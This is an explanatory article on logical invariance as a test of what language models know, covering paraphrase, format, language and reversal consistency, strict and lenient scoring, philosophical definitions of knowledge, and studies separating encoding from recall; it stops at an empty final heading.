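# Logical invariance as a test of what language models know

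## What the test asks and how it is scored

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text and answer questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that the English rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model knows this, a tester can ask where Oasis played their first gig, at which club the band made its live debut, whether it is true that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, or which famous band started there. If the model holds the fact, one would expect it to answer all of these questions correctly. Often it answers only some of them correctly, and researchers disagree about what that shows.

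Logical invariance is the property that a model's answer keeps its content when an equivalent query takes the place of the original one. Write a(q) for the answer that the model gives to query q. Logical invariance then requires, for any two equivalent queries q and q′, that

a(q) ≡ a(q′)

where ≡ stands for "has the same content as". Equivalent queries are queries that the tester takes to have the same correct answer, or to turn on the same fact, because of what they mean; testers can be wrong about this. Sameness of content is looser than sameness of words, so "the Boardwalk" and "at a club called the Boardwalk" count as one answer. Alfred Tarski used invariance for a different purpose, to define which concepts belong to logic: on his proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* explains, these are the ones that stay the same however one permutes the objects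 under discussion.

### What testers count as equivalent

Testers change a query in six main ways. The table applies each of them to the question "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

| Kind of change | Example of an equivalent query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | QUESTION – where did Oasis play their first gig? ANSWER – | The Boardwalk |
| Paraphrase | At which club did Oasis make their live debut? | The Boardwalk |
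| Change of task, to multiple choice | Where did Oasis play their first gig? A: the Haçienda. B: the Boardwalk. | B |
| Change of task, to true or false | True or false: Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. | True |
| Change of language | Où le groupe Oasis a-t-il donné son premier concert ? | Le Boardwalk |
| Reversal | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis |
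| Logical transformation | True or false: a band that did not play its first gig at the Boardwalk is not Oasis. | True |

Formatting changes do not alter the question itself. The examples listed in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) include replacing paragraphs with bullet points and changing delimiters, punctuation or capitalisation. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) presents the same multiple-choice question about what plants need to make food in four layouts, some nearly identical and some organised quite differently.

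A paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same answer in the same kind of task. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model write the paraphrases and discarded any whose word overlap with the original reached 80%, to exclude trivial edits such as a moved comma. Turning an open question into a true-or-false one also changes the task, because the model has to judge a statement instead of producing a name. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, built a large test of this kind by writing each of 11,842 multiple-choice items as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open question, with three paraphrases per format.

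Invariance across languages is usually called crosslingual consistency, which *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) defines as the extent to which models return consistent answers to equivalent queries in different languages. Recent models are far from fully consistent. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares 30 models' answers to the same trivia questions in six languages. Many models did better in some languages than in others, even when their training data included all the languages concerned.

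Testing reversal requires a convention for which part of a fact is the subject and which is the object. Calderon and colleagues follow the order of the source text, treating what it names first as the subject and what it names later as the object. A direct question asks for the object, while a reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject.

Logical transformations reword statements using rules of logic rather than synonyms. The contrapositive turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, give the example of the premise that all animals are mortal, which could be replaced with the premise that immortal beings cannot be animals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the term "logical invariance" in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* and work with three other rules: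 material implication ("if A, then B" becomes "not A, or B"), double negation ("A" becomes "not not A") and De Morgan's laws ("not both A and B" becomes "not A, or not B"). They rewrite the rules given in a small reasoning problem without changing its facts or final question.

As the last column of the table shows, the wording of the right answer sometimes changes with the question. Raganato and colleagues include pairs in which the answer flips. If every triangle is green, the answer to "Is it certain that every green figure is a triangle?" is no, but the answer to "Can there be a green figure that is not a triangle?" is yes. Because answers can change in this way, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish invariance from equivariance. A model f is invariant under a change g of the input if f(g(x)) = f(x), so the output stays the same. It is equivariant if f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),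 so the output changes in a way that matches the change of input. Reversal requires equivariance. The definition of logical invariance given above still covers it, provided that "content" means what question and answer assert together. "The Boardwalk" in reply to the direct question and "Oasis" in reply to the reverse one both assert that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk.

### How a model arrives at an answer, and where it can fail

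Training a language model sets its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in most current systems. To answer a query, the program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes from the weights a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y = y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a query x is therefore a product:

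p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Sampling means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Many recent models write intermediate text, called thinking or chain of thought, before their final answer. The model computes each later token partly from this text, so thinking can change the answer.

Because of sampling, a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so testers have to separate this noise from the effect of the wording. Faghih and colleagues switch sampling off and use the deterministic output. Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers to each question and count the question as answered correctly if more than half of the gradable answers are right. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their original problems repeatedly to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. Between the original problems and logically equivalent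 versions, 21.1% to 37.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, which they estimate is about 20 percentage points above the chance level. Their paper dates from October 2026, but the three models it tested (o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B) came out in 2025.

Invariance can also apply to a model's probabilities instead of its answers. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) requires that rewording a prompt without changing its logic leave the distribution over continuations approximately unchanged. This is a harder test, since a model that gives "the Boardwalk" a probability of 95% under one phrasing and 55% under another will answer both correctly without sampling, even though its confidence depends on the wording. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence should belong to the whole class of equivalent questions,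 because a belief about the world should not vary with the phrasing.

A wrong answer can result from a failure at any of three stages. The first is encoding, the storing of a fact in the weights during training. Information stored this way is the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed to text that a user supplies or the model looks up. Researchers can't read a fact directly from the weights, so every study has to measure encoding indirectly. Calderon and colleagues show the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the answer. They either let the model complete the sentence or ask it the question at that point, and they count the fact as encoded if the model succeeds at either task.

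The second stage is recall, in which a model produces an encoded fact in answer to a query. It may complete the original sentence about Oasis correctly but name the wrong band when asked who started at the Boardwalk.

Reasoning execution comes last, and it matters when the answer requires a step beyond recalling facts. Suppose the question is whether Oasis played their first gig in the city where the band formed. A model could write in its thinking that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis formed in Manchester, and then conclude "no". This is a reasoning-execution failure because the model recalled both facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In a knowledge failure, the model answers wrongly because its weights do not hold the fact or because it does not recall it. The puzzles about green triangles supply all their premises in the question, so errors on them are weak evidence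 of which facts a model has stored.

Authors differ on whether failed recall counts as missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues say a model knows a fact only if it correctly answers all four of their questions about it, a direct and a reverse question in two phrasings each. If the model has encoded the fact but cannot recall it on even one of those questions, they call the fact encoded but not known. Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one paraphrase as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently. The two groups could therefore agree on the grade of every answer about Oasis and still disagree on whether the model has the knowledge.

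### Accuracy, consistency and the two criteria

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is the share of cases in which the answers to equivalent queries agree. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) measures the spread of a model's results on one mathematical statement as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of phrasings that the model gets right. This measure peaks at 0.5 when the model gets half the phrasings right, and it is zero when p = 1 or p = 0. A model that wrongly rejects a theorem in every phrasing is therefore perfectly invariant, even though its accuracy on that theorem is zero. To avoid rewarding consistent errors, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in another language.

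*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that is always right must also be consistent. A rise in consistency may therefore be only a by-product of a rise in accuracy. To control for this, the paper proposes comparing consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both right, pairs with one right, and pairs that are both wrong.

Between these extremes, accuracy can stay steady while many individual grades change. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when they took the most common grade across all wordings of each question. Yet the two grades differed for 13.9% of the questions. Some of these will have changed between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. The rest were gains and losses that nearly cancelled out.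 *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, found a similar contrast when it tested 15 models on 1,200 problems in four forms each. Strong models lost only 1–5% in accuracy when the form changed, but most of the models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems. The best systems were fully consistent on over 48%, and people on over 98%.

Two criteria turn such records into a count of facts. Under the strict criterion a model gets credit for a fact only if it is right on every equivalent query. Under the lenient criterion it gets credit if it is right on at least one. Suppose a tester takes 100 facts, puts each in three phrasings, and obtains this result:

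| Phrasings answered correctly | Number of facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 180 |
| Two | 15 | 30 |
| One | 10 | 10 |
| None | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 220 |

Accuracy is 220 out of 300, or 73.3%. The strict score is 60%, and the lenient score is 60 + 15 + 10, or 85%. Accuracy alone would not show that, for 25 of the 100 facts, the answers were right with some phrasings and wrong with others.

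This pair of scores has several names. Faghih and colleagues call them reliable and maximum capability. Liu, Zheng and colleagues write pass^4 for the share of items that a model solves in all four of their formats and pass@4 for the share that it solves in at least one. They count a format as solved if the model gets two of its three paraphrases right. They then divide pass^4 by pass@4 to find what share of the items solved in at least one format are solved in all four. The corresponding ratio in the example is 60/85, about 71%.

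Each added phrasing gives a model another chance to fail the strict criterion and to pass the lenient one, so both scores depend on how many phrasings the tester uses. If a model were right 90% of the time, independently on each phrasing, its strict score would be 73% with three phrasings and 53% with six. In tests of nine models in May 2026, Thomas and Thomas found strict scores from 50% to 82% over about six phrasings, and they attribute most of the spread between models to this compounding of errors across phrasings. They therefore also examined only the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the standard wording. Rewording still overturned Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of these and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%, a difference that theorem difficulty cannot explain.

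Guessing inflates the lenient score especially. On true-or-false questions, random guessing gets at least one of three phrasings right 87.5% of the time and all three right 12.5% of the time, so a lenient score of 85% would be very weak evidence of knowledge. On open questions with many possible answers, the same score would be much stronger evidence. In the example, the errors cluster on particular facts. If each answer had had an independent 73.3% chance of being right, whatever the fact, the strict score would have been about 39% and the lenient score about 98%.

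The remaining 25 facts, which count toward the lenient score but not the strict one, can be interpreted in four ways. One is that the model does not know them, because knowing a fact means answering every equivalent query correctly. Another is that its weights hold all 25, but recall succeeds under some phrasings and fails under others. A third is that the model's knowledge depends on the form of the question, so it has learned how to answer certain wordings rather than a single underlying fact. The fourth is that the model recalls what it needs each time, but some phrasings lead it to make a mistake in getting from the facts to the answer.

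## The view that knowing a fact requires the same answer every time

On the strictest interpretation, a model knows none of the 25 facts that it gets right in some phrasings and wrong in others. The argument for this has five steps:

1. To know something is to know a proposition, meaning what a sentence says, and the same proposition can be put in many sentences. A person who knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk knows the same thing in English and in French.
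2. Equivalent queries ask for the same proposition.
3. Whatever a person or a model knows is true, so answers that come from knowledge of one proposition agree in content.
4. The model's answers to two equivalent queries disagree.
5. Therefore at least one of these answers did not come from knowledge of the proposition.

Suppose a model answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where Oasis played their first gig and "the Haçienda" when asked at which club they made their live debut. The second answer is false, so it can't express knowledge. The argument doesn't show whether the model knew the first answer, guessed it, or learned to continue one particular string of words with that name.

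### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion is about the two answers, and it is weaker than the claim that the model does not know where Oasis first played. The stronger claim follows only if a model that knew this would have used its knowledge both times, and that assumption could be false for several reasons.

A model's answers can disagree because of sampling noise. If it gives "the Boardwalk" a probability of 90% under both wordings, two sampled answers will still disagree about 18% of the time. The model may also understand the two queries differently. In one query, it might take "live debut" to mean the band's first live appearance on television, and answer that question correctly. Or it may know the fact but make a mistake in recalling it or in carrying out the reasoning.

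Testers can remove the noise by turning sampling off, and they can reduce misunderstandings by checking their paraphrases, though a human check shows only that people read the two queries the same way. Slips are much harder to rule out, because a tester who sees only final answers can't tell whether the model lacks a fact or failed to retrieve it.

Calderon and colleagues close this gap by definition, since they count a fact as known only if the model answers all their questions about it correctly. A practical argument for this definition is that people attribute knowledge partly to tell others whom they can rely on, and a user who asks once, in her own words, cannot tell whether her wording works. Faghih and colleagues add that dependence on wording is unfair, because people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, background and command of the language, and the model then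 serves some of them worse than others. However, the definition makes inconsistency a lack of knowledge by stipulation, so a failed test is no longer evidence about what the weights contain.

### From single sentences to classes of questions

Early tests of factual knowledge credited a model with knowing a fact if it answered correctly under one wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes LAMA, a widely used protocol from 2019. A tester takes a fact from a database, turns it into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and counts the fact as known if the model fills the gap correctly. Yet the same model may put "Hamburg" into "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __".

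Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the channel that first showed it. They inserted many subjects into each sentence and compared a model's answers across all the sentences for the same relation. They tested models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, released in 2018 and 2019. BERT-large, the most consistent, gave the same answer to both sentences in only about 61% of pairs. Elazar and colleagues concluded that these models were not suited to representing knowledge robustly. The figures are now dated because the models were small and nobody had trained them to answer questions in conversation, but later researchers reused the method and the dataset.

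Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, use rewording to distinguish a model that has encoded a fact, such as that Paris is in France, from one that has memorised sentences stating it. Only the first model should be expected to be equally sure of "Paris is a city in France", "Paris is a French city" and the French translation. They tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, all released in 2023, using about eight paraphrases per item and translations into French and Polish. The models' confidence often varied across these versions, and the paper suggests that models do not always encode facts independently of their wording.

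The strength of this evidence depends on how one measures confidence. One of the five methods that Mahaut and colleagues compare takes the average probability of the words in a statement. This changes with the phrasing even if the model knows the fact equally well, because some phrasings are less common than others. Another method trains a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether a statement is true. Instability in a probe's predictions is better evidence, and Mahaut and colleagues found probes the most reliable of the five methods, but the instability may still come from the probe rather than the model.

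*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, states the view in terms of probability. Write [x] for the class of all wordings of a question and [y] for the class of all wordings of an answer. Let A[x] be the right answer to the question, which differs between the various ways the world might be, and let P be the probabilities that the model gives to those ways. The model's confidence in an answer is then

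c([x], [y]) = P(A[x] = [y])

This formula contains no particular wording, so confidence in this sense cannot depend on one. The paper justifies using probabilities with the Dutch book argument, which treats a confidence as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the answer is right. If a model priced the bet on the Boardwalk at 0.55 under one wording and 0.95 under another, someone could buy it from the model at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one, gaining 0.40 whether or not Oasis first played there.

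The paper tested this on 1,500 facts from ParaRel, with two wordings each, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model from 2025. It drew 16 answers to each wording and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The two shares differed by 0.163 on average. Sampling noise could account for a good part of this difference. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time under both wordings, two batches of 16 would still differ by about 0.13 on average. But noise should shrink as the number of answers grows, and the average spread between wordings on six models rose from 0.438 to 0.508 when the number of answers per wording increased from 4 to 16, so noise is unlikely to explain everything.

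The paper treats c as a standard to compare models against, without assuming that any model has a single coherent set of probabilities. If measured confidence changes with the wording, either the model has no single coherent belief, or it has one that the measurement does not capture. The five-step argument has the same gap, but for answers instead of confidence.

### What definitions of knowledge require

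Philosophers define knowledge differently, and some definitions require more consistency than others. Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophers' definitions into conditions on a language model. In the table, p is a proposition, and a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives.

| Definition | The model knows p if | Consistency required |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies p is false | Complete, across all logical consequences |
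| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for the belief | None beyond the belief itself |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | p is in the model's store of knowledge | None |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes it only because of something that aims at truth | None stated |
| Predictive accuracy (J. L. Austin) | the model probably knows p, in the true-belief sense, and also the relevant things that follow from it | Partial, across relevant consequences and most of the time |

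Different definitions of knowledge can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the true-belief definition the model does not know that they are. On the justification definition it does, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite their eggs. It also knows this on the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same four answers, which suggests that knowing a fact does not require complete consistency.

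The five definitions apply to propositions and don't mention wording, and two paraphrases express the same proposition. A model that answers "Berlin" to one phrasing and "Hamburg" to the other has therefore not neglected a consequence of something it believes. Instead, it is hard to decide whether the model believes that Berlin is the capital at all, because its confidence is high under one phrasing and low under the other. A defender of the strict criterion can say that belief requires high confidence under every wording, but the definitions are equally compatible with averaging over wordings or taking the most favourable one.

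The strict view has only limited support among professionals. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition. The virtue definition had the most support, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The true-belief definition was rejected by 49% of the philosophers but accepted by 52% of the computer scientists. To keep the survey short, the researchers left out this definition's requirement to believe everything that follows, so even those who accepted it did not endorse its demand for consistency. The two definitions with the most support do not explicitly demand consistency, although it would be hard to credit an answer to intellectual virtue if it changed with an irrelevant change of wording.

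In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model's internal state should be called a belief. They propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use means that the model must draw on the state in producing its output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. If they are right, there is no reason to expect a sharp line at perfect consistency. There is more reason to credit a model with a belief if it gives the right answer under nine wordings out of ten than if it does so under two, but the strict criterion counts neither model as knowing the fact.

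Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is the best evidence of what a language model believes. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside an open model, which they can't do with a brain. This favours looking for an internal marker of truth over comparing answers. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model has a state that meets their requirements.

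A language model may have no obligation to be coherent. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's strength of belief from the probabilities it gives to its next words, and conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. The five-step argument relies only on the principle that nobody can know something false, which holds whether or not the model ought to be consistent. Norms of coherence matter for the further claims that an inconsistent model is defective and that models should have coherent probabilities.

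### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested how often answers change without sampling noise, using questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511 questions, many of which invite a common misconception) are factual. GSM8K (989 school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder problems) cover mathematics. The 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, two Llama 3 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and six Qwen 3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025 or earlier, although the paper appeared in July 2026.

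GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". After the filter for near-copies, the same model judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. These checks remove much of the doubt about whether the paraphrases are equivalent, but not all of it. When GPT-5 also had to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, GPT-4.1's grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade in 2.0% of cases, down from 3.1%. For GPT-3.5, the rate stayed at about 12.7%.

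Average accuracy changed little between the original wordings and the paraphrased sets, mostly by 0 to 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. Grades on individual questions were far less stable. Qwen 3 0.6B received conflicting grades within 47.6% of its sets of GSM8K paraphrases, the highest figure in the study. For GPT-4.1, the share was 29.7% on SimpleQA, 21.0% on TruthfulQA, 15.1% on GSM8K and 7.7% on MATH-500. These figures are inexact, since a more detailed table in the same paper implies about 39% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

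Some of the conflicts the study counts are between a wrong answer and no answer. Its main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across wordings. The factual benchmarks have three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA questions right in the original wording and 6.8% by the most common grade. Even if those two sets of questions didn't overlap, correctness would have changed on only 15.9% of questions, but the mismatch rate is 21.8%. The remaining mismatches, at least 5.9% of questions, must be changes between incorrect and not attempted.

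The paper also reports how often right answers became wrong or missing, and the reverse. From these rates one can work out how each model's mismatches on SimpleQA divide up:

| Model | Right, original wording | Right, by majority | Mismatch rate | Changes to or from a right answer | Changes between wrong and no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 5.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
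| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 8.8% | 5.2% |

About three-quarters of GPT-3.5's mismatches therefore don't involve facts it could state. If a model names the wrong club under one wording and declines to answer under another, neither response came from knowledge, and the five-step argument adds nothing. Such changes show that the wording affects whether the model guesses. By contrast, nearly two-thirds of GPT-4.1's mismatches involve a right answer given under one wording but not the other.

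The grades also hide some disagreements. Two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect", so a model that names a different wrong club each time looks perfectly stable. Faghih and colleagues also measured how often the answers themselves matched on the mathematics problems, where answers are easy to compare. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the most common grade covered 87.6% of the wordings on average, but the most common number covered only 78.3%.

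On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording (the lenient criterion) and 25.0% in all of them (the strict criterion). Someone who accepts the strict criterion must therefore say that about a third of its correct answers to the original questions did not show knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the original score was 76.3%, the lenient score 85.7% and the strict score 58.5%. The strict scores for the mathematics benchmarks are unreliable, because the paper gives GPT-4.1 both 70.0% and 87.2% on GSM8K. Wrong answers on those benchmarks may also come from mistakes in the working rather than a lack of knowledge.

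If these models had only memorised the benchmark, rewording its questions should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. That is roughly what happened on SimpleQA with GPT-3.5, which lost 41.5% of its correct answers by majority and gained only 1.6% of the others. GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its correct answers and gained 7.2% of the rest, which were more numerous, so gains and losses almost exactly balanced. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone can't explain the pattern.

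With thinking switched on, Qwen 3 32B's strict score on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, although the two scores cover somewhat different sets of questions. On SimpleQA, however, its mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. The model gets only about 4% of those questions right, so thinking had little knowledge to bring out, and most of the changes were again between a wrong answer and no answer.

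The researchers also had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six of them then got slightly more SimpleQA questions right, which the paper interprets as partly recovering knowledge the models already had. But some of these models may have gained by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but also from 39.5% to 68.2% incorrect, because it declined to answer far less often. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 improved on this measure, but only from about 44% to 45%.

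### The objection that people would fail too

People also contradict themselves when asked the same question in different words. If knowledge required consistency under every wording, the objection goes, people would know very little, and a test that people also fail can't show that language models in particular lack knowledge. Studies of human inconsistency, and theories that a person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments, start from this point.

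The objection does not refute the five-step argument, because the argument's conclusion is also true of people. A witness who names two different clubs did not speak from knowledge both times. The objection is stronger against the strict criterion as a definition of knowledge. Someone who has facts firmly in mind might still slip on 2% of questions, through haste or mishearing. If she were asked about each fact in nine wordings, she would slip at least once on about 17% of the facts. By the strict criterion she would not know those facts, but that is not how people use the word "know". A defensible version of the criterion has to allow for occasional slips, which makes it a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief would suggest.

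People and models can be compared by their degree of consistency. In InvariantBench, people were fully consistent on nearly all the problems and the best systems on only about half. People therefore come close to passing that test, contrary to the objection. But InvariantBench tests problem solving, and its result may not carry over to recalling obscure facts. Faghih and colleagues did not test people on their paraphrases, so it is unknown whether a well-read person would keep a larger share of her correct answers on SimpleQA than GPT-4.1, which kept two-thirds.

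A defender of the strict view can also argue that a model's errors have a different cause from a tired person's. A tired person's slips have little to do with phrasing, and she will probably answer correctly if she hears the same question again. With sampling switched off, a model that fails on one wording should fail on it every time, because the wording itself causes the failure. The failure is therefore not bad luck, but the model may still have the fact, since wording can affect people in the same way. Someone may fail to recall the name of a club, then remember it at once when the question is put differently. Most of us would say that she knew the name all along.

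## The view that the fact is stored but not recalled

For some researchers, a language model can be like the person who remembers the club's name only after hearing the question in different words. In their view, one correct answer can show that the weights hold a fact, provided that guessing cannot explain it, and wrong answers to equivalent queries are then failures of access. The argument has four steps:

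1. A specific correct answer, such as "the Boardwalk", comes from a stored fact, from information in the query, from inference, or from luck.
2. For some answers, testers can rule out the query, inference and luck.
3. In those cases, the weights hold the fact.
4. Rewording a query does not change the weights, so they still hold the fact when the model answers an equivalent query wrongly.

The fourth step is hard to dispute, because training ends before testing begins and the model uses the same weights for both wordings. The second step is much harder to establish. The third is a little vague, because weights that produce "the Boardwalk" from one wording might store something narrower than the fact that Oasis first played there.

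Whether a fact is missing or just not recalled matters to developers because the remedies may differ. In a summary of their work from August 2026, Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for larger models or more training data, while further training after the main phase, or having the model think before it answers, might also help with unrecalled facts.

### Competence and performance

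In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, her use of it. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models have a similar gap between what they know and what they can retrieve. They also mention the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot produce a word they know.

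The analogy is imperfect because a model's failures, unlike a tired person's slips, can come from the wording of the question. The weights that store a fact also determine whether a given query retrieves it, so the failure to retrieve "the Boardwalk" under one wording is also a product of what the model learned. Any wrong answer could be called a performance failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs evidence beyond the failed answers. Calderon and colleagues look for this evidence by restoring the passage in which a fact appeared, and Gekhman and colleagues look for it in the model's internal states.

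### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training data. It contains 2,150 facts with ten tasks each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

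In the two encoding tasks, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it or answer a question about the bassist's name. The four knowledge questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as a person might type it, with "the three guys from Friends Again" in place of "three former members". The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

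The researchers tested 13 models, all released in 2025, with and without thinking. At eight answers per task, this produced about 4.5 million answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade of the question is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Partly right or evasive answers do not count as correct. A model passes a task if g(q) > 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four questions.

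Each fact then falls under one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
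| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

For every model, about 0.5% or less of the facts were classified as known without thinking but not encoded. Calderon and colleagues attribute these to noise or grading errors and leave them out.

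Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 26–34% without thinking (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). Of the facts that each model does not know without thinking, about 93% are encoded in Gemini 3 Pro, about 88% in GPT-5, and only 14% in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. If the encoding tasks measure what they are meant to measure, most factual errors by the strongest models in the study are failures of recall, while the smallest model mostly lacks the facts.

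The definitions produce part of this gap, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact but all four others to know it. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard for it. In real results, a model that passes one task on a fact is more likely to pass the others, which makes this artificial gap smaller.

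Using only the direct questions avoids some of the problem, because it leaves out the reverse questions, which are harder for most models. The direct questions ask for the same name that completes the passage. GPT-5 answered both correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it failed at least one on about one encoded fact in six. The comparison is still uneven, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two, while this measure requires two in two.

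In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Facts that a model encodes but does not recall directly rise from about 14% to 40%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. But a larger model has more encoded facts that it could fail to recall, so a fairer measure is the share of encoded facts that it recalls directly. In their figures, this share rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion, which suggests that the larger models in this family are better at both storage and recall.

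### Popular and rare facts

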